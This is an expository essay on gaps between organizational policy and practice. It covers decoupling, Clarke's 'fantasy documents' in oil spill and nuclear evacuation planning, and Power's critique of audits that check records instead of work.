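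They expect means–ends decoupling mainly where results are hard to measure, because nobody can then show that a faithfully performed activity is useless. Insiders who believe in a policy also make it more likely. A sustainability manager, for example, will carry out the sustainability policy conscientiously and argue for its budget, whether or not anyone knows what it achieves. A fragmented environment has a similar effect. When a regulator, an insurer, a large customer and a campaign group each want something different, the organization may set up an office or a report for each, and nobody is responsible for what they achieve together.

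This kind of decoupling can do more harm than the older kind. The teacher who quietly taught fractions at least gave her pupils what they needed. If her school strictly enforced the algebra requirement, she would teach algebra and fill in the forms, and her pupils might learn neither subject. According to Bromley and Powell, organizations with this kind of decoupling develop a more complex internal structure as they add staff to monitor and evaluate activities whose effects are unclear. These organizations also go through one reform after another and often divert resources from their core goals.

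Their claim that means–ends decoupling has become the more common kind is plausible but hard to test. Counting cases would require measuring the results of many policies, and according to the theory, the problem occurs mostly where results are hard to measure. More than a decade later, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) still called for research on what companies' social responsibility programs do for society and the environment, not just on whether companies carry them out.

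Efforts to close the gap between policy and practice can also widen the gap between practice and its intended results. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, comment on a paper by the management scholar Frank Wijen about voluntary sustainability standards. Wijen argues that the bodies behind these standards try to prevent sham compliance by writing precise, uniform rules and rewarding producers who follow them. More producers then comply, but conditions differ from farm to farm and forest to forest, and uniform rules leave producers less freedom to do what would help their land. He sees a trade-off between compliance and achieving the standard's goals.

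### A school that enforced its policy

Enforcing a long-neglected policy can be painful even if the policy is a good one. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long professed accountability, the idea that teachers should be judged against common standards, but it let them run their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal began enforcing the policy and supervising work that her predecessors had left alone.

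Hallett calls this recoupling, the process by which a loosely connected policy and practice become tightly linked. The teachers, who called the change "turmoil", had built their routines and their sense of what a good teacher did on the understanding that nobody would interfere. Once that understanding was gone, they were much less certain about what was expected of them, and they began to fight the principal over how the school should run.

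Meyer and Rowan would have predicted roughly this, since they thought organizations keep policy separate from work partly to hide such conflicts. Hallett studied one school and one principal, and another principal might have managed the change with less bitterness. The turmoil also does not show that the old arrangement was better for the children.

But the study does suggest that a policy is harder to put into effect the longer people have worked without it. The staff of a new organization may accept a strict safety rule as part of the job. In a twenty-year-old organization that has always had the rule and never applied it, enforcing it means telling experienced people that what everyone used to accept is now misconduct. A manager who foresees this has a reason to put off enforcement, which makes it harder still.

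### What helps an announced policy become practice

The nuclear industry did better than the chemical industry with a similar arrangement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that they competed less because the government regulated their business. The institute also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

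The chemical association could not easily have copied this, because antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on each other. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company and impose penalties. An outsider has less reason to go easy on a company or to use the penalties against a rival. Their candidates include government regulators, independent certifiers, the press and campaign groups, some of which could punish a company only by publishing what they found. But the buyback research gives reason to doubt that outsiders' access to information is enough, because investors could have looked up the purchases and still rewarded the announcement.

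Someone inside the organization also has to want the policy carried out and be able to insist on it. In the buyback study, this was a board that did not owe its position to the chief executive, though the small effect suggests that an independent board is a modest safeguard by itself. Short and Toffel's finding about plants with poor records suggests that a sincere promise may not be enough either, since a plant that has failed for years to control its emissions may lack the equipment or skilled staff to do better.

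The remedy also depends on why the gap exists. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational companies under similar pressure to act responsibly, and found both deliberate and accidental decoupling. Some managers faked compliance, typically where outsiders knew much less than they did about the company's conduct. Others muddled through. Their stakeholders wanted incompatible things, the managers disagreed about how to respond, and different parts of the company went different ways without anyone planning it. Better information for outsiders should discourage faking, but it would do less where managers first need to agree on what their policy requires.

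All these studies were possible because someone outside the company, or with unusual access to it, could find out what it did. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a federal law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

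## Plans for disasters that no one can control

Nobody can check a plan for evacuating a region after a nuclear meltdown the way King and Lenox checked the chemical industry's promises, because the meltdown will probably never happen. If the plan is useless, the people who wrote it may well never find out.

In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke asked how organizations plan for disasters that no one can control. A power company can use its experience to plan for storms, but not for a meltdown. If it still has to show that it is prepared for one, it will probably write a plan with the same kinds of maps, telephone lists and chains of command, though nobody knows whether following the plan would help. Clarke calls such a plan a "fantasy document" and thinks it serves mostly as a symbol of control.

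The term came from Clarke's research trip to Alaska in 1989, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground. He describes the trip in a 2010 essay for the University of Chicago Press, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. In the public library at Valdez, where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Later, in Anchorage, he told a former oil industry worker that the plans he had been studying "read like fantasy documents".

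### How a fantasy document gets written

The process usually starts when a regulator makes a permit or licence conditional on a plan. The company could reply that nobody knows how to handle the disaster. Clarke told Grist that oil companies don't say this because anyone who described a real worst case on the open sea would have to admit that little could be done, and that would create "a big political opportunity for somebody".

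Planners facing a disaster they can't control look for something familiar that it resembles. Clarke calls these resemblances apparent affinities, and they are often real up to a point. Evacuating people before a hurricane and after a meltdown both take roads, buses and shelters. But unlike a meltdown, a hurricane can be seen coming for days, and many people have been through one before. Similarly, Clarke writes in the 2010 essay, oil companies took assumptions that suited small spills in sheltered waters and applied them with little change to huge spills. A planner can list 50 times as much equipment for a spill 50 times larger, but the oil keeps spreading while the equipment is on its way.

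The planners then put the result into expert language. Economists often distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Guillén thinks the book's key contribution may be its argument that fantasy documents help organizations turn uncertainty into an acceptable risk. Planners do much of this with numbers. If a planner writes that 15 percent of the spilled oil will evaporate, the figure looks like a measurement, even if he has nothing to base it on.

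A regulator has to accept the plan, and needs one to exist almost as much as the company does. An official who rejected every plan because none would work would in effect close the port or the power station, and few officials have the authority or the wish to do that. Clarke told Grist that because the public needs energy, "we are all involved in an elaborate charade". After he gave a talk on fantasy documents at a conference of regulators and industry people, a man in the taxi queue quietly agreed with him, adding that "we kind of have to pretend" otherwise.

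Guillén credits Clarke with showing that fantasy documents result from conflict among companies, agencies, local governments, courts, consultants and protesters, and not just from the scheming of a few powerful people.

### Oil in Prince William Sound

Alyeska, the company that runs the Alaskan pipeline for its oil company owners, had promised to direct the clean-up of any spill from tankers carrying the pipeline's oil through Prince William Sound. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) examined Alyeska's 1987 plan and interviewed about twenty representatives of the organizations involved. The plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. It had scenarios for spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels (a barrel is 42 US gallons). State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario over Alyeska's objections. Alyeska's planners began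 that scenario by saying that such a spill was highly unlikely, and gave it about two pages.

The planners assumed almost ideal conditions. Waves would be under two feet high and the wind would blow at five knots. All the agencies would understand one another and do their part on time. Skimmers, which lift oil off the water, and booms, the floating barriers that hold it in place, would reach the ship within five hours. Crews would recover 100,000 of the 200,000 barrels at sea, including some oil first washed off the rocks, and another 30,000 from the shore. A further 60,000 would evaporate or disperse naturally, leaving 10,000 in the environment.

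Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez hit Bligh Reef and began to spill about 260,000 barrels of oil. For more than two days the weather was nearly as favorable as the planners had assumed. Two months later the National Response Team, a group of 14 federal agencies, reported to the President. Its report, *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), called Alyeska's large-spill scenario "remarkably similar" to what had happened.

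The response was nothing like the scenario. The barge that should have carried the boom was unloaded, and Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive. Clarke reports that Alyeska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into fine droplets, when an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. On the third night a storm drove the oil onto the beaches. By then, crews had recovered, burned or dispersed about 1.5 percent of the oil.

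*Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes gaps in Alyeska's preparation for a major spill. Alyeska officials said they had assembled equipment and staff only for the "most likely" spill, which they put at 1,000 to 2,000 barrels. For the larger scenario, the company relied on whatever it could bring in from outside. It had disbanded its dedicated response team in 1981 and given the job to other staff as an extra duty. Nobody had held a field exercise to test whether the people and equipment could deal with a major spill.

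Planners who prepare for the most likely spill confuse how often a spill happens with how much it matters. Suppose that over thirty years a port has ten spills of 1,000 barrels and one of 200,000. The most likely spill is a small one, but the large one accounts for 95 percent of the oil spilled.

Neglect could account for a large share of the oil that escaped, but even perfect preparation would have left more than half of it in the sea or on the shore. Coast Guard officials told GAO that after a major spill, crews can typically hope to recover no more than 10 to 15 percent of the oil. An expert working for GAO estimated that with the much larger stock of equipment that Alaska had by August 1989, and ideal conditions for using it, they might have recovered 35 to 45 percent. That is around 100,000 barrels, compared with the roughly 4,000 that crews had dealt with when the storm came. Clarke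 puts more weight on the limits of the technology. He doubts that any amount of boom would have held the oil, though some people believed that crews could have surrounded it in the first two calm days.

He also thinks greed can't be the whole explanation, since the state's environment department approved Alyeska's plan. According to Polasek (1989), Alyeska's representative told the state commission investigating the spill that the federal Interior Department had approved it too. Alaska wasn't an especially lax state either. GAO notes that many other states let companies decide whether to have a plan, and the Coast Guard believed it had no power to require one.

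Six plans covered Prince William Sound in March 1989. The National Response Team found that they didn't refer to one another or set out a workable chain of command. It wrote that, without realistic worst cases and enough equipment, the plans had "an unreal quality" and had arguably encouraged a dangerous complacency.

Clarke himself attributes the complacency to what he calls a disqualification heuristic, a habit of mind that filters out bad news and keeps the good. About 8,700 tankers had passed safely through the Sound in 12 years, and people treated this as proof that the system worked. When the Coast Guard admiral who later took charge of the federal clean-up heard about the grounding, he said, "That's impossible. We have the perfect system." Air safety inspectors, by contrast, welcome even inaccurate reports of danger, Clarke observes, because a false alarm may still reveal a weakness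 nobody had thought of.

### Evacuating Long Island

The Shoreham nuclear station stood on the north shore of Long Island, where most routes off the island run west through New York City. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required nuclear stations to have emergency plans for the surrounding area. Local governments normally helped to write these plans and supplied the police to carry them out. But in 1983 Suffolk County, where the station stood, decided that no evacuation plan could work and refused to take part. The station's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic.

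In a 1996 article about Shoreham, Clarke and Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex technologies, argue that organizations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to others and to themselves. The plans rest on little or no experience and are often wildly unrealistic. They see this as one reason organizations that run high-risk technology don't learn. A company that believes its evacuation plan will work has no reason to look for evidence that it won't, and without an accident that evidence is unlikely to turn up by itself.

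Unlike the plans for Prince William Sound, Shoreham's evacuation plan was never put to use. It failed as a symbol because the county and the state refused to treat it as credible, and in 1989 the company agreed to close the station before it had ever run commercially. A fantasy document seems to need an audience that is willing to go along with it. In Alaska the audience depended on oil, which supplied about 85 percent of the state government's budget. On Long Island many residents already disliked the station for its enormous cost as well as its danger, so the county had a motive to call the plan impossible, just as the company had a motive to call it sound.

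### Delivering the mail after a nuclear war

American civil defence planners prepared for an event with even less precedent, a nuclear attack. In the early 1980s they proposed to move more than 100 million people out of cities and other likely targets in the days before one. According to Guillén, Clarke thought the planners relied on a likeness to local natural disasters that was essentially a fantasy. Ambulances, food and doctors come to a flooded area from places that the water didn't reach, but after a nuclear war there might be no unharmed places to send them.

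The US Postal Service had its own plan, which specified who would replace managers who died and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked which survivors would be sending letters or cheques, and who would be left to receive them.

The Postal Service knew more about delivering mail than anyone in the country, and with some trucks and a few surviving managers it could perhaps have carried out parts of its plan. But the plan absurdly assumed that there would still be a society that needed mail. People who know their own job well can plan it in detail without asking whether anyone will still need it done.

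### The Gulf of Mexico in 2010

Although Alyeska's plan had been of little use in the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress responded partly by requiring many more plans. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required companies that drill offshore to write plans for the worst spill they might cause. It also required new tankers to have double hulls.

In April 2010, a deepwater well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. In its regional spill plan, which the Interior Department had approved, BP put the worst case at 250,000 barrels a day and claimed to have enough equipment to deal with it. The government later estimated that the well released about 60,000 barrels a day at first, roughly a quarter of what BP had said it was ready for. The spill lasted nearly three months.

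At a House of Representatives hearing that June, members compared BP's plan with those of four other large oil companies and found them nearly identical. Several included provisions for protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and some gave the telephone number of an expert who had died years before. The similarity fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations under the same pressure produce similar structures. The walrus provisions also suggest that nobody at the companies or in the government had read the plans carefully.

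Clarke had not chosen this case for his book, so it is a fairer test of his theory than Alaska. In his essay, written while the oil was still flowing, he thought it highly likely that BP and its partners had assumed their shallow-water methods would work just as well in deep water, though he said he did not yet have definite details. They could have learned from a well in the Gulf that blew out in 1979 and leaked for nearly ten months. Its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, had also failed.

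He also predicted that BP would not recover 20 percent of the oil, which was his definition of success. He wrote that nobody had ever done so on open water. By the government's estimate, skimmers collected about 3 percent of the oil and burning removed about 5 percent, so he was right about cleaning up the sea. But engineers also captured about 17 percent at the well itself, a technique the plan hardly mentioned, using equipment that they partly improvised that summer.

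### Reports on what went wrong

Organizations also write documents after a disaster to show what they have learned. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that these are often fantasies too. They are written to prove that someone in authority has "done something", and are generally not about the disaster's real causes. Outsiders can't easily test whether an organization has learned anything, so people mostly ignore the reports once they come out.

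*Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (Birkland, 2013), a summary for general readers, describes how responses to disasters can fail to produce useful lessons. Sometimes officials change the law before anyone has investigated, as Congress did with the USA Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001. Sometimes they hold an inquiry that states the obvious or protects them, and Birkland puts the White House report on Hurricane Katrina in this group. They may also adopt changes that have little to do with the investigators' recommendations. People with an existing cause can use a disaster to promote it. Engineers, for instance, tend to find that the country needs to spend more on infrastructure.

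Birkland doesn't think all inquiries go this way. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators traced the loss to foam that had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA then inspected heat shields much more closely and took steps to stop the foam from doing such damage. In other cases, a careful inquiry leads to no changes because of the cost or political opposition.

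The same lesson recurs in official disaster reports, which is some evidence for his view. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of such reports in the United States, says that dozens of them call for a sound command structure. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a review for the governor of Florida said that no single person had been in charge. The National Response Team had said much the same about Alaska three years earlier. But repetition doesn't prove that the reports were for show, because putting one person in charge of a dozen agencies that have never worked together may simply be very hard.

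Birkland also uses Clarke's term more broadly than Clarke did. The planners Clarke studied promised control over events that nobody knew how to control. A dishonest report on a hurricane need not attempt anything impossible, since its writers could have found the causes if they had wanted to. If "fantasy document" covers every report written mainly for effect, the term no longer identifies the problem of planning without experience.

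### Recognizing a fantasy before the disaster

Clarke studied the Alaskan plans after the spill had discredited them, so a sceptic might suspect that a fantasy document is just a bad plan whose flaws have come to light.

In Alaska, though, many of the warning signs were visible years earlier. In January 1977, five months before oil began to flow, a state official pointed out that Alyeska had committed the same 11,000 feet of boom to three jobs. The large-spill scenario assumed fine weather in a place known for storms. Alyeska's planners wrote that dispersants would be difficult to apply because the equipment had to come from Arizona, but still presented them as an important option. Recovering 50 percent of the oil was far beyond what crews had achieved in earlier large spills, as anyone who checked would have seen.

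That last question also helps to separate a fantasy from ordinary bad planning, which is a failure to do something that others have managed. Alyeska had not kept a barge loaded with boom, which is not difficult. But its plan also included recovering 100,000 barrels from the open sea, which no one had ever done. BP's plan contained both kinds of fault too, with its walruses and its claim to be ready for 250,000 barrels a day. A company can correct the ordinary faults through diligence, but not the fantasies, because no method exists for carrying them out.

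Precedent is an imperfect test because people sometimes succeed at things for the first time, as the engineers at BP's well did. Clarke tends to treat events that nobody has experienced and events that nobody can control as the same, though they only overlap. Organizations can also find substitutes for experience. In his 1989 report, Clarke contrasted Alyeska with airline pilots and nuclear operators, who practise emergencies in simulators. A nuclear company may therefore plan seriously for a failure inside the reactor building while its plan for the towns outside is a fantasy.

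A plan deserves the most suspicion when nobody has done what it describes and its writers have avoided the available ways of testing whether it could be done. They could hold a drill in bad weather, test equipment under the conditions it would face, or ask a hostile expert to attack their assumptions. An outsider can look for such efforts in an oil spill plan or an AI developer's risk report before anything has gone wrong. This check works less well for nuclear war plans, because planners can rehearse only parts of the response, such as the telephone calls.

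### Whether a symbolic plan can do good

Guillén's main complaint about *Mission Improbable* is that Clarke is inconsistent about what fantasy documents do. In some places Clarke seems to say that they have no effect because organizations go on working as before, which is close to decoupling. Towards the end he says that the plans make organizations less vigilant and less likely to learn, and that people may take less care to prevent an accident if they believe they could clean up after it. Guillén suspects that the second view is right but wants clearer and better evidence for it.

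Prince William Sound offers some support for it. Alyeska disbanded its response team and the Coast Guard cut back its ability to monitor ships while everyone had approved plans on file. But 12 years without a major accident would probably have had the same effect. GAO says the existing precautions had seemed acceptable because of that record, and nobody can say whether people would have been more careful without a plan.

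Fantasy documents can do some good. Clarke calls parts of the Alaskan plans "fine models", and the maps and contact lists would be useful in a small spill. Alyeska had listed 136 sensitive places that crews should try to protect, including the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, but no official body protected the hatchery in the first days after the accident. Local fishermen, who presumably knew about the hatchery without the plan, pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved it.

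Critics can also hold a company to a written promise. Because Alyeska had written down five hours and 50 percent, investigators could measure how badly it had failed. They did so only after the oil had reached the beaches, but a legislator or a journalist could have used the same figures in 1988, before the spill.

The legitimacy an organization gains from such a plan may not last. Clarke hypothesized in 1989 that companies that claim more control than they have make the public angrier when something goes wrong, though one state's experience can't establish this. He called the earlier agreement a spurious consensus, because oil companies and officials had taken the lack of public opposition as consent to a danger that no one had seriously debated.

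He recommends that organizations admit their limits. People who were told openly that nobody can clean up a large spill might still want the oil, he told Grist, but they might charge the companies more in advance and pay the places most exposed to the danger.

If Alyeska had admitted in 1987 that crews would probably recover 10 to 15 percent of a large spill, everyone would have had a strong reason to spend more on keeping tankers off the rocks. GAO thought the Exxon Valdez might not have run aground if a tug had kept escorting it, if the harbour pilot had stayed on board, or if the Coast Guard had been able to track it as far as the reef. After the spill, Alaska required escort vessels and pilots to stay with tankers until they had passed the reef.

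## Audits that check records instead of work

The obvious remedy for a plan that nobody intends to follow is to send someone to check. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, an official could have gone to the harbour and checked whether Alyeska's barge had any boom on it. In the 1980s British governments began sending people to check on work almost everywhere, but Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubted that they were finding out much about the work.

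Power made the case in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and then in his book *The Audit Society* (1997). Meyer and Rowan had expected organizations to avoid inspection and inspectors to go along with it, but Power studied audits that were frequent and often strict. Such an audit can be honest and still miss a danger, because the auditors spend their time on the organization's records.

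### Why Britain began to audit so much

An audit once mainly meant that an independent accountant examined a company's accounts and told the shareholders whether they gave a fair picture of its finances. By the 1990s people also spoke of medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits. In 1983 Britain created the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils in England and Wales, and the National Audit Office, which examines central government. Both checked how well public bodies spent money, in addition to whether they had accounted for it. Panels first graded university departments on their research in 1986, and from 1989 the government expected hospital doctors to take part in medical audit.

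Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. The Conservative governments of the 1980s wanted public services to run more like businesses, with their own managers and budgets, an approach known as new public management. But ministers who gave hospitals their own budgets still had to answer to Parliament for the money. Regular audits let them give up daily management while keeping some control, or at least the appearance of it.

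Even people who disliked these audits found them hard to oppose. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) describes transparency as an ideal that survives criticism partly because it is so vague. For example, a head teacher can complain about an inspector's silly form, but if she objects to inspection itself, parents will wonder what she has to hide.

Christopher Hood and colleagues counted the bodies that oversee British government and found that spending on them roughly doubled in real terms between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, while the civil service shrank by about 30 percent.

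### Checking the checks

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to find out whether the chemical works with the evacuation plan is ready for a gas leak. To test this directly, she would need a full-scale drill with 6,000 people, or an expert knowledge of gas clouds and traffic that she probably doesn't have. So she checks instead whether the company has a system for keeping itself ready. She finds out which manager is responsible for the plan, whether he reviews it every year, and whether somebody tests the siren. Power calls this checking of the company's own checks the "control of control".

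An accountant could once go through most of a small firm's receipts, but nobody can do that for a company with millions of transactions a year. Financial auditors therefore examine the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment, and test a sample of the records.

The sampling can be quite rigorous. If the chemical works has 1,000 maintenance forms and one in ten is unsigned, an auditor who picks 25 at random has only about a 7 percent chance of finding all 25 signed. When she finds no gaps, she can be fairly confident that nearly all the forms are signed, but she still doesn't know whether the fitter looked at the valve.

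Auditors can only check what leaves a record, so organizations start producing more records. A foreman who walks round the site every morning sniffing for gas is doing something useful, but an auditor can't confirm it. The company gives him a form to fill in, and later perhaps a longer form and a clerk to collect it. His round is now auditable because it leaves a record. He may still walk the site as carefully as before, but he could also fill in the form at his desk without doing the round.

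Auditability can also influence an organization's stated goals. "The manager reviews the plan each year" is easier to audit than "everyone gets out before the gas arrives", so it is more likely to become the official standard. Power argued in a 1994 book chapter, also called "The Audit Society", that auditing helps create the standards that auditors then apply.

The British quality standard BS 5750, which contributed to the international ISO 9000 series, certified a firm's management system and left product quality to the firm. Critics joked that a company could be certified to make concrete life jackets as long as it made every one according to the documented procedure.

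Power's argument, like Meyer and Rowan's, applies best where outsiders cannot easily judge the result. An outside reviewer of an AI developer's risk report faces the same choice as an auditor, between examining the company's procedures and examining its models.

### Medical audit and the surgeons' afternoon

Power thinks audits can go wrong in two opposite ways. In decoupling, an organization keeps the audit away from its real work, much as Meyer and Rowan described. In colonization, the values of the audit take over the work.

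Medical audit in the National Health Service (NHS) shows how decoupling can happen. The 1989 reforms described it as a systematic, critical analysis of the quality of care, including its results for patients. Doctors ran it themselves and mostly kept the findings confidential.

Suppose a surgical department spends one afternoon a month on audit. An audit assistant pulls 40 sets of patient notes and checks whether each contains a signed consent form and a legible account of the operation. She finds that 34 do. The surgeons agree to do better and send the managers a one-page summary, and the managers tell the health authority that all their departments hold monthly audits. One surgeon's patients get infections twice as often as his colleagues' patients, but the surgeons never discuss this because the department chose to audit note-keeping. The assistant's checks and the monthly meeting satisfy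 the demand for audit, and the surgeons go on operating as before.

A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. The inquiry reported in 2001 that the hospital had plenty of data. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, had become worried and collected his own figures on deaths, and he had trouble getting colleagues to act on them. His work was also a medical audit, but he counted deaths instead of checking the notes.

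Good notes do matter, and the surgeons may sincerely think so. But the hospital has paid for a safeguard it does not have, and the health authority thinks the safeguard exists.

### Research assessment and the grateful email

Power illustrates colonization with a story about a university researcher that he calls "not entirely fictional". A company's chief executive emails her to say that her published work helped him make important changes. She is pleased and thinks little more about it.

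Then her university has to report on the effects of its research outside academia, as British universities did for the national assessment of 2014, where "impact" counted for 20 percent of the result. She is deeply sceptical, because she believes in research for its own sake and thinks its benefits reach society indirectly, for example through teaching. But her dean strongly encourages her to write a case study, and the email now serves as evidence. She writes the study with help from a newly appointed "chief impact officer", and the outside assessors give it the highest score. The dean congratulates her, says he shares her misgivings, and receives a bonus.

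People start to call her an "impactful" researcher and ask her for advice. By the end of the story, she and the colleagues she advises are seeking emails like the first one and editing them to stand up to an inspection.

Nobody in the story lies or puts up a front for outsiders, and the company did use her research. But the email, once a by-product of useful work, is now something she works to obtain. She may now prefer projects with a client who will write to her afterwards, and abandon a difficult question that might take fifteen years. Or she may do more work that is useful to people outside the university, which was the purpose of the policy. Power does not say which, and it would be hard to tell from her records.

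Power's "decoupling" is close to what Bromley and Powell call policy–practice decoupling, and his "colonization" is one way that means–ends decoupling can arise. In his 2019 article, Power describes the audit society as means–ends decoupling on a very large scale.

Real organizations do adapt to what outsiders measure. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools, whose deans widely disliked the published rankings. The deans still paid close attention to the figures behind the rankings, such as how many graduates had found jobs, and resisting the rankings often extended their influence.

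In the early 2000s, the English ambulance service had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) found that some services reported many response times just under eight minutes and very few just over. Some staff had evidently altered the times. But reported performance also improved a great deal, and part of that improvement was probably real, so the target likely helped some patients.

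### Why a failed audit leads to more audit

Audit has mostly kept its buyers despite repeated failures, and Power's explanation begins with how hard it is to say when an audit has failed. The public tends to expect a company's auditor to detect fraud or warn of a coming collapse, while auditors say their job is only to give an opinion on the accounts. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. In his 1994 chapter, Power argued that the gap suits both auditors and regulators, since auditors can charge for the high level of assurance people imagine and regulators can appear to provide it.

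Even when everyone agrees that an audit failed, they usually blame the particular auditor. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Andersen broke up within a year. Congress responded mainly by requiring more auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, required managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls every year and auditors to report on those controls, and it set up a new board to inspect the auditors.

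The new law may still have been the right response, just as it is sensible to inspect other bridges more often after one collapses. But more auditing is a poor remedy when the earlier auditors looked at the wrong things, because the new ones will probably look at the same things more thoroughly. In the imaginary surgical department, doubling the number of audit afternoons would improve the notes but not reduce infections.

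Regulators also have few alternatives. Employing enough engineers to watch every chemical works would be very expensive, and a regulator who responded to a disaster by trusting companies more would soon lose the job. Power concluded in 1994 that cutting back on audit, and leaving people to themselves, had become "literally unthinkable". That was an exaggeration, since British ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission and closed it in 2015, though councils still have auditors.

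### Records kept in case of blame

Power wrote another pamphlet for Demos, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), about what happens to professionals who expect someone to hold them responsible. A doctor has to manage the risk to her patient, but she also faces the risk of a complaint or lawsuit and of damage to her hospital's reputation. Power called these dangers to the professional and her organization secondary risks, and he argued that people were spending more and more of their attention on them.

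The result is defensive writing. An engineer who thinks that a tank will probably last another ten years may report that its condition "was consistent with its age at the date of inspection, subject to the limitations set out in Appendix C". No one can blame him for this, but the plant manager learns very little about whether to replace the tank. Power feared that experts would avoid exercising judgement at all, which is itself dangerous. He wanted public debate to accept uncertainty and to allow for honest, reasonable decisions that turn out to be wrong.

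Meyer and Rowan had already noticed that a document on file can protect managers after a failure. A company can want both that protection and a reassured public, and a plan that promises a full evacuation on page 1 and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy on page 90 may serve both purposes.

The 2019 article adds that fear of blame makes people do more than the rules require. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies and their advisers documented their internal controls in far more detail than the law called for. So the regulator may have asked for only a small part of a firm's thick file.

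### How record-keeping takes hold inside an organization

Critics pointed out that Power's 1997 book did not explain how audit persists in places where most people complain about it. Power built his 2019 model to explain this, starting from the audit trail. In bookkeeping, an audit trail is the chain of documents that lets someone trace a figure in the accounts back to the original receipt, or a receipt forward to the accounts.

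Power extends the idea to any record of performance. Staff first produce "primary traces", his term for simple, standardized records such as a ticked checklist, a questionnaire or a timesheet. Others then combine the traces into an account of the whole organization, such as an annual report or a hospital's score. Most researchers had studied the finished accounts, but Power thinks the making of the small records matters more because staff do it day after day.

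In the model, people both resist the records and are drawn to them. They resist because they find the records crude and at odds with their own idea of good work, and Power calls this "push". The "pull" is that a number simplifies a complicated job and can confirm that they are good at it. Many academics, for example, regard citation counts as a poor measure but look them up anyway.

When a new requirement arrives, staff comply because they have to, criticize it openly and may fake the records. With repetition, the records take up more of their time and the organization builds systems around them, so objecting becomes tiring and perhaps risky for their careers. Critics then ask for better forms instead of asking to abolish them. Finally, people treat the records as a factual account of their performance and start to produce records nobody has asked for. The researcher in Power's story goes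 through all these stages. Power predicts that the more often people produce the records, the more real the records will seem to them and the more they will want to extend the method elsewhere.

Fear of blame should speed this up, and so should an influential department whose standing depends on the records, while a weaker one should slow it down. Michael Power contrasts risk and compliance officers, whom directors need because the law makes directors personally responsible, with a diversity officer who might run one half-day training session a year and have only the attendance certificates to show for it. People used to rating hotels and restaurants may also accept ratings at work more readily.

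How well record-keeping fits existing work also matters. An airline pilot who ticks a box before take-off checks the aircraft and creates a record at the same time, and pilots usually design the checklists themselves, so they have little reason to resist. A bank told to demonstrate that it has a good "culture" has no such habit to build on, and its staff are more likely to tick boxes without doing anything else. This is probably the article's most practical idea for regulators. A record that people need for their own work is harder to fake without noticing, and more likely to be accurate, than one they make only for the auditor.

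The model also leads Power to a milder view of audit than he took in the 1990s. An abstract value like sustainability has little effect inside a company until somebody turns it into tasks and records, and any record will distort it to some degree. He notes that Sarbanes-Oxley paperwork, much criticized as box-ticking, eventually got companies and the public to pay attention to internal controls.

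Power's article contains no new data, and its strongest claim, that staff stop criticizing records once they have produced enough of them, is doubtful. If it were true, veteran doctors and teachers who complain knowledgeably about paperwork should be rare. Power himself says it seems unlikely that critical reflection would disappear entirely.

### The case against the audit society

The accounting historian Josephine Maltby made the sharpest attack in *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), a close reading of Power's 1994 chapter. She complains that Power never defines audit. He wrote that what auditors do matters less than how people use the idea. If so, she replies, a gym's "training audit" of a customer's muscles belongs in the theory, as does a project in which Scottish schoolchildren audit their own snacks. Counting everything called an audit could mean mistaking a fashionable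 word for a change in how society works.

This is a good objection to the claim that audit had exploded, but it does less to weaken Power's account of how checkers shift from examining work to examining records. That account depends on what checkers do, whatever their checking is called. Researchers studying workplace safety audits, for example, can look for this shift without settling whether Britain is an audit society.

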